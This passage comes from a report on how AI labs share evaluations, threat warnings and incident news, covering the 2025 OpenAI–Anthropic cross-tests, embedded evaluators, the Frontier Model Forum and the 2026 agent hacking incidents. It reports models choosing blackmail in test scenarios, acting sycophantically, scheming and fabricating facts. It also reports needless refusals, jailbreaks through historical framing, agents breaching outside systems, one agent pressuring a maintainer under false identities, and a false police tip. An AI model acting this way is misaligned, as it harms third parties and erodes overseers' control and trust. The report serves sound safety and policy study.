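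Evaluation results are also useful for marketing, so a lab may publish only the scores that make its model look good. A buyer can put more trust in a test that a rival chose, although the rival may want to make the model look bad. The model's developer may benefit most, because a rival's test can reveal faults that the developer's own staff never looked for.

| What a lab shares | What others gain | What the lab risks |
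|---|---|---|
| A test | They can run it on their own models | Developers may train on it |
| Results | They can compare models that took the same test | Bad publicity, and clues about what its models can do |
| Access to models | They can look for faults the lab missed | Leaks of know-how, and less control over what becomes public |

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported how OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did on Anthropic's tests. OpenAI (2025) reported how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did on OpenAI's tests. Each company also included its own models for comparison, and the two exchanged results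 before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other little access beyond what a customer could buy. Each tested the other's released models through the API, the paid connection that software developers use. The main exception was that each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning from Anthropic, as it does from customers, so Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed it, but OpenAI could quote Claude's written reasoning in its report.

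Anthropic mainly looked for harmful tendencies. An agent based on Claude invented situations and played the user, and another Claude model graded the conversations, usually without being told which model it was grading. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests. When their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with serious crimes, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, clearly doing so in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

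Anthropic also tested models in fictional scenarios designed to tempt them into blackmail. OpenAI's o3 did so 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%, but Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for those two models, so their rates aren't comparable with Claude's.

OpenAI tested whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resist attempts to get round their refusals, avoid making up facts and avoid scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of them). On one password-protection test, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up, though OpenAI had restricted tools such as web browsing. On scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

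Claude also scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on a set of 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automated grader, which tended to mark a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success. The Claude models' one real weakness was that they sometimes answered a harmful question if the user asked how people had done such things in the past.

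Both companies warned against close comparisons. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. Other tests were more likely to expose the weaknesses of their maker's own models. OpenAI had written the prompts for one test by attacking its own models, and Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. The exchange was therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing which company's models were safer.

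### What the companies did with the results

OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It also valued tests in areas it had explored less, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders or starts to talk strangely in long conversations. So the companies' knowledge of testing differed enough to make an exchange useful. Anthropic said testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tests.

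Both companies also reported that their newer models behaved better. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, made up fewer facts and was harder to misuse. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 about a month after the tests ended, so Anthropic's findings probably had little influence on it. In their summaries, neither company credited any particular improvement in its models to the other's tests.

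OpenAI thought standard testing software would make another round easier. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought releasing tests publicly could reach more developers. The two companies don't appear to have published a second round by late 2026. One exchange can't show whether labs would keep trading evaluations year after year, as the steel engineers did with their know-how.

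### Testing Claude and building with it

In late July 2025, after the tests but before the companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, violating terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's.

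Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but said it would still let OpenAI use the model for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped arrange the companies' joint safety exercise, told TechCrunch that the cut-off was unrelated to it. The line between safety testing and commercial use is hard to enforce because a lab can use the same coding test to assess a rival's dangerous abilities or to see whether its own next model will sell.

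### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab and can see things that customers can't, such as training data and unreleased models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring them in too and give them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI was under pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test.

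Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish safety information that would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can study the secret material and publish only a conclusion. This partly avoids the problem Arrow described, because outsiders can learn whether a safety claim is sound without learning the know-how behind it. For example, OpenAI would not publish how much training went into GPT-5.4 Thinking, but an evaluator could check the figure and report whether it weakened OpenAI's argument.

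Anthropic gave the most access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, the part rivals might most like to copy. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

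OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the evaluators' work with two of the arrangements at Anthropic. It draws partly on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limit |
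|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The section on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether its monitoring would notice | Narrower than METR had proposed |
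| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Sees only approved models, documents and staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will check whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried during use inside the company, and whether its reasoning would reveal an attempt. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the team may see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The team is therefore not free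 to follow every lead. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

Transluce has less time, but its assignment is closer to what rivals did in 2025. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training by cheating). A rival can use OpenAI's published tests to find faults in its own model, but it can't tell which of OpenAI's private tests are weak. Transluce also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

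Critics argue that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. The criticism seems a fair description of the first phase. Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to what both companies promised, although Anthropic, like OpenAI, chose who would evaluate it.

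Embedded evaluators can also spread testing methods between rivals that don't deal with each other directly. METR works at both companies, so its staff can use what they learn from one lab's failures to write better tests for the other. They could also carry commercial know-how between the labs, which may be one reason OpenAI's rules require conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

### The planned standards body

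Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set common standards for testing. The idea grew out of a proposal Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026, which TechCentral describes in *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Labs would at first volunteer their strongest models for review up to 30 days before release. A standards body would check the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and passing could later become a legal condition for release in the US. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

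On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). People familiar with the plan hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

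According to 李's Chinese summary of that article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA might support outside testing before release, certify auditors, set rules for reporting incidents and specify how labs should carry out their voluntary promises. The organisers had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some organisers doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

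Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices US brokers, but a government regulator oversees it, and most brokers have to join. If SAFA has neither feature, it could end up more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care than the nuclear industry's INPO. Its members would still have some reason to follow the rules, since a failure might lead the government to impose stricter ones. Some people in the industry fear that the founders could write standards that shut out competitors, which is partly a question for antitrust law.

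### Who takes part

So far, the labs that have cooperated most closely on evaluations have had models of similar strength. OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals when they tested each other's models, and Google, the third company behind SAFA, is also among the leaders. This fits the evidence from steel, where engineers preferred to trade with people who knew as much as they did. It fits less well with Askell and colleagues' expectation that near-equal labs would find it hardest to cooperate on safety, though swapping tests of released models doesn't delay either lab's next release.

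Google had comparable models in mid-2025 but didn't join the exchange, so similar strength was not enough by itself. The partners also both sell access to models whose weights they keep private, as Google does, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

Meta's absence may have more to do with politics than capability. The organisers don't expect SAFA to assess Meta or most open-weight developers in its first round. Mark Zuckerberg also publicly opposed an earlier White House plan for a joint public-private regulator. The founder of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, argues that security comes from broad access to models rather than from restricting them.

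Companies further behind the leaders have been willing to accept tests by outsiders. Mistral and Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and six other AI companies in backing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a declaration that commits them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A company can make this promise without having its own tests, but a direct exchange requires each side to have tests that the other wants.

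## What labs share about threats and incidents

Warnings are easier to exchange than tests because Alder can warn Birch even if Birch has nothing to offer in return. How much a warning harms Alder depends on whose failure it describes. If criminals have found a wording that gets past the refusals of both labs' models, Alder loses almost nothing by telling Birch. If Alder's own agents have broken into a hospital's computers, telling anyone invites lawsuits and frightens customers. AI labs have a standing agreement to exchange warnings about attacks, but they have mostly handled news of their own accidents case by case.

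### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| Category | Examples | What a member reveals by sharing it |
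|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), tampering with training data | A weakness that its own model may have |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, and signs that they are at work | Little about how its models work |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting without supervision | How far its models have got |

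Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving filters, designing evaluations and creating training examples that correct a known fault in a model.

These limits are meant to stop members from using safety information to compete. If Alder warns Birch that its new model can plan a cyberattack without help, Birch may use that knowledge to build safeguards but not to build a better product. But Birch will still know that such a model is possible, which may encourage its own research. Members therefore probably have more reason to withhold news about capabilities than news about attackers.

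The Forum has published little about how the agreement works in practice. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its progress update of February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The update gives no figures for how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or how many came from each company. It also mentions no penalty for a member that withholds a warning.

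Without any figures, outsiders can't tell whether six companies exchange warnings every week or two of them send most of the warnings. A count alone would not show their value, though, because one good warning can be more useful than a hundred trivial ones. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, similarly told Congress in June 2026 that information channels should favour useful signals over volume (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

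Members may also struggle to tell whether other members are sharing what they find. Steel engineers heard from one another which firms gave no help, but a lab that has found a jailbreak and kept quiet looks the same as one that has found nothing. The main protection against free-riding may be that a lab gains little by keeping quiet, since customers rarely choose a model because its rival has an unpatched jailbreak.

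Members have also begun to agree on how to describe what they find. Late in 2026 the Forum released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. With a common scale, an engineer at Birch can judge whether Alder's warning needs attention tonight or next month. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The announcement quotes managers from five of the six members, all except Meta, praising the scale.

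### Developers outside the Forum

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and is committed to safety, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are not members. In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try exchanging information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

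Keeping the group small makes more sense for the valuable ideas in Stein's model than for warnings. An attacker who can't get past Alder's safeguards may use another company's model, so telling xAI about a jailbreak would also protect Alder from the consequences of an accident at xAI. But members may worry that a larger group would leak more, and a leaked collection of jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers.

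Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported in August that another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, intended to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats involving AI agents. If the two groups don't pass warnings to each other, a company may not learn of threats reported to a group it doesn't belong to.

### An exchange about Chinese competitors

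News emerged in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies exchanged information to spot and block attempts and work out who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude in breach of its terms.

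The lawnmower example shows why rivals would cooperate here even if they cared only about profit. Suppose Alder and Birch both know the blade trick, which saves $20 per mower, and a third firm, Cedar, does not. (These figures are again invented, and the firms again choose quantities.) With three firms, the profit formula becomes

(A + 3xᵢ − xⱼ − xₖ)² / 16.

If Cedar never learns the trick, Alder and Birch each earn (10 + 6 − 2)²/16, or $122,500. If Cedar copies it, each earns (10 + 6 − 4)²/16, or $90,000. Keeping the trick from Cedar is therefore worth $32,500 to each of them, but Cedar can copy it from either. Alder gains nothing by guarding its own factory if Birch leaves its factory unguarded. So Alder should tell Birch how to recognise Cedar's spies, since Birch would learn nothing about making mowers from that.

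This exchange is good evidence that close rivals can cooperate against a common threat. It fits the argument that labs share when one lab's failure also hurts the others, except that the damage here includes lost sales. One person familiar with the findings said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost the labs billions of dollars in annual profit. The three companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on this distillation. The exchange doesn't show that labs would share something that lowered their profits, and it doesn't contradict the prediction that they withhold technology from each other.

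The companies also give a safety reason. Meserole told Congress that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. This danger is plausible, so a lab could join the exchange out of concern for safety as well as for market share. Separating the two motives would require comparing how much the labs share about distillation with how much they share about threats that don't reduce their sales, and the Forum publishes no such breakdown.

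Even this exchange has been limited. People familiar with it said the companies were unsure how much antitrust rules allowed them to share.

### The incidents of 2026

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Alder shares information when it tells Birch that users have been taping down the safety handle. It reports an incident when it files a form with the authorities because a blade has injured a gardener. Recalling the mowers is part of its response. The Forum shares information among its members, but it said in slides for a government workshop that month that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

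A series of incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. In each, a lab's models reached outside systems they were not supposed to touch, mostly during evaluations of their hacking skills. The dates below come largely from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and the companies' own accounts.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When others learned of it |
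|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | No date given | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
| OpenAI's models and an unnamed website | No date given | No date given | OpenAI announced it on 4 August |
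| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July |
| A Meta model and an unnamed company | No date given | When its contractor, Irregular, notified it | The press reported it on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it that day |
| A Google model and three companies | May | No date given | Google confirmed it on 18 September after a newspaper asked |

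OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably to blame. Hugging Face had therefore warned the public four days before that discovery. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* notes that this first warning did not name OpenAI.

The Medicare case took much longer to come out. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't announce the case until 98 days after the event, following a telephone call with Sam Altman, and he complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The published dates don't show whether OpenAI knew in June and was slow to tell Australia, or found out only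 in September because its monitoring was at fault.

### How one disclosure led to others

There is clear evidence that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explained that it began a review in response to the Hugging Face incident, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests the day the review began and had identified the three breaches by the next day. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*, reported that Anthropic had not noticed them before. This is only Anthropic's account, but the company had little to gain by admitting that it only looked because of a rival's mistake.

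The three breaches were hard to find by chance. They involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, and neither of the two affected organisations it reached by 30 July had detected anything. Without OpenAI's announcement, the breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

A contractor then seems to have passed the news to Meta. Irregular, which tests how well models can hack, had built the tests in which Anthropic's models got out. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic said that neither company knew of the problem until the July review. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular later told Meta that one of Meta's models had also breached an outside company. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another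 company during testing* quotes Irregular as calling it exactly the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find the fault, which led Irregular to warn Meta.

The same Irregular test had also affected OpenAI, a person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz. OpenAI disclosed that case on 4 August, the day before Meta disclosed its own, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Google's breaches also happened in tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed them six weeks after Meta's case became public, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked. If Google found the breaches itself in May or learned of them from Irregular in the summer, it stayed silent for weeks, but it could also have found out much later.

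OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to the Forum, but none of these accounts mentions a warning passed through it. Members could have used its private channel without saying so. The agreement doesn't fit such accidents very well, because the "threats" it covers are attacks on models, and in these cases the models were the attackers. A member could probably report the models' behaviour as a capability of concern, but a contractor's faulty setup doesn't clearly belong in any of the three categories. Irregular, which most needed to know about the fault, isn't a Forum member.

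Anthropic's case also shows that the main obstacle was noticing the breach, not willingness to share. About three months passed between the earliest breach and its discovery, but only six days between the discovery and the public announcement. Alder can't warn Birch about an accident that Alder hasn't noticed. A warning from Birch is useful partly because Alder learns what to look for, as the operators at Three Mile Island might have learned from the fault at Davis-Besse.

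Four announcements came within 16 days, from OpenAI on 21 July to Meta on 5 August. The timing suggests that disclosure also becomes easier after another lab has gone first. A lab looks less careless when others have already admitted similar mistakes, because the problem then appears to be industry-wide. Some security experts told reporters that OpenAI's announcement may have given Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes. But the shared contractor explains the timing at least as well, since several labs had reason to search for the same fault in the same fortnight.

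### How much stays private

Outsiders were the first to make many of these events public. A victim, a head of government, and journalists each revealed at least one, and outside researchers found others. On 25 September Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Three days later it reported similar attempts on a Canadian government site in May and June, but it could not confidently link those attempts to OpenAI.

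Government testers have also published findings before labs did. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents had taken unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The tests deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't a failure rate for products on sale. In one run, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. Anthropic published the results of its own review of that run on 23 October, eleven weeks after the institute's report, and acknowledged that its model had been very difficult to divert from the attack.

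Anthropic has also searched much further back than it did in July. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that this wider review found four hacking tests in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner. That suggests the July review had found most cases of this kind. It doesn't show how many other kinds of accident nobody has searched for. One accident of a different kind was the false tip that a Claude model sent to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October.

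Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 publicly reported cases in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The cases took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) gives the main results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from the agent's first action to disclosure | 70 days |
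| Incidents with a full explanation of the cause | 24% |
| Incidents with the exact model and version named | 12% |

These delays combine the time it took to notice an incident with the time it took to announce it, so they don't measure secrecy alone. They also leave out incidents that companies never disclosed, and including those would make the median longer. A clearer sign of reluctance is that about three quarters of the disclosures did not fully explain the cause, which would help Birch avoid the same accident.

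The total may be far larger than 59. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Most may be trivial, such as an agent opening a public web page it didn't need to visit. Announcing each of these separately would benefit nobody, but a lab could still publish how many incidents of each type it had found. This would embarrass the lab somewhat but reveal very little know-how.

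### What the law requires

Companies exchange warnings through the Forum voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to an authority.

| Place | What developers must report | To whom, and how soon | What rivals see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Death or injury from a stolen model or one out of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
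| New York, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's yearly report |
| European Union, since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths, grave harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No right to see the reports |

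A voluntary EU code adds deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. California also exempts the reports it receives from its public records law. Confidentiality makes it easier for labs to be frank, but Birch may learn about Alder's accident a year later, as one anonymous case included in a total. An authority could pass on the lesson sooner without naming the lab, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but none of the three laws requires it to send these warnings to other developers.

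California's law probably would not have covered most of the 2026 incidents, since the published accounts mention no deaths or injuries. Its deception clause applies only when a model evades its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Some of the breaches might have fallen more clearly under European rules if they had caused serious damage to property. But the faulty test setup was worth knowing about because it could affect several labs before anyone was hurt.

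The Forum argues in its May brief that voluntary channels are better for near misses like these. If the law required a report for every odd event, regulators might receive so many that they overlooked the serious ones. The Forum also doesn't want a company to trigger a legal duty to report merely by telling its peers about a problem, because companies would then share less. This would suit its members, who would face fewer penalties, but the airlines' experience with protecting pilots who report mistakes supports the reasoning. However, the Forum has published nothing that would let outsiders check whether its members use the voluntary channels.

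In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, took a step towards common terms for these events by publishing voluntary practices for "control incidents". The term covers significant actions that a highly capable agent takes beyond the limits of its task or of human oversight, without instructions from its operator or an attacker. It fits what happened at Hugging Face much better than the Forum's three categories do.

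None of the legal deadlines would have made Anthropic disclose its breaches sooner. The time limits in California and New York start when the developer discovers or identifies an incident, and the deadlines in the EU code also depend on what the developer knows. Anthropic disclosed its breaches six days after finding them, well within California's 15-day limit, and the three months before it noticed the first one would not have counted toward that limit. A lab that never searches its records can therefore stay within the deadline, and searching carefully would give it more incidents to report.

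## Whether antitrust law holds sharing back

A lab may keep quiet about a jailbreak to protect its business, or because its lawyers have warned that talking to a rival is risky. Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, limits the agreements competitors may make. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government to explain what kinds of joint safety work the law allows, but the government had not done so by late 2026.

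### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are unlawful in themselves ("per se"), so firms can't defend them by showing benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The mower makers, with the same invented figures as before, illustrate the difference. Alder has the blade trick and Birch has the deck press. Each sells 4,000 mowers at $220 and makes a profit of $160,000. If they swap methods, each firm's profit rises to about $218,000 and the price falls to about $207. If they instead agree to limit output to 3,000 mowers each, profits rise to $180,000 per firm and the price rises to $240. Both agreements help the firms, but only the swap helps buyers. A court would probably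 condemn the limit on output without further inquiry and judge the swap by its effects.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One argued that the 1978 ruling may prevent courts from accepting AI safety as a justification for reducing competition.

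| Act | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety technique | Section 1 doesn't apply, because a lab can do this alone | A deal with rivals about what to publish |
| Exchanging vulnerability reports | Rule of reason, with low risk | Adding prices, costs or release plans |
| Agreeing common tests | Rule of reason, with moderate risk | Tests that shut out smaller rivals |
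| Agreeing to slow development or delay a release | Possibly unlawful in itself | The risk is hard to avoid, because the agreement limits output by design |

A lab can also slow down alone without breaking Section 1, even if its rivals then choose to do the same. The legal risk arises when labs make promises to each other. OpenAI's charter, for example, says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. Carrying out the promise could therefore involve an agreement between competitors to limit output.

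### Felstead's case for clearer rules

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that fear of antitrust action can deter useful cooperation even if the labs would win in court. Lawsuits are expensive, and a company that loses a private one normally pays three times the damage it caused. His 2025 paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists activities that labs might avoid for this reason, including joint testing, reporting near misses to each other, sharing alignment methods and pooling computing power for safety work. In a later article, he suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 because they feared scrutiny. That is a guess, and it would explain the choice just as well if they wanted to hide unreleased models from a rival.

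Felstead proposes four remedies. In one, Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects, and a firm that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would let labs agree to pause when they find a specific danger, such as a new hazardous ability, if the pause is temporary, public and open to review.

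Congress could also pass a law modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors without waiting for Congress. Labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it would challenge a particular plan.

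Each remedy has limits. A business review can take months, too slow for a warning about an attack already under way. Guidelines are quicker to use once they exist, but they don't bind state governments or private plaintiffs. A legal exemption would protect labs best, but lawmakers would have to define safety cooperation narrowly enough to keep firms from using the exemption as cover for a cartel.

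### What protection labs have now

The legal position in early December 2026 is less favourable to cooperation than it was two years earlier.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on collaboration between competitors (2000) | Explained how the agencies judged joint work and described low-risk "safety zones" | The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and later sought comments on a replacement |
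| Policy statement on cyber threats (2014) | Says that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to break antitrust law | In force; the Justice Department is considering an update for AI |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Reduces the legal risk of joint research | In force, but excludes limits on output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Exempts exchanges about cyber threats and defences | Expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it |

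The 2015 act might already cover some exchanges between labs, such as a warning about hackers trying to steal a model's weights. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it also covers safety research, but recommends a separate exemption because this is uncertain. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives voted to extend the act to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version stalled.

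In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an antitrust exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about certain serious risks, including weapons, loss of control over AI and theft by hostile countries. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first told the Justice Department in writing what danger they wanted to address and what they planned to restrict. Price-fixing would remain illegal.

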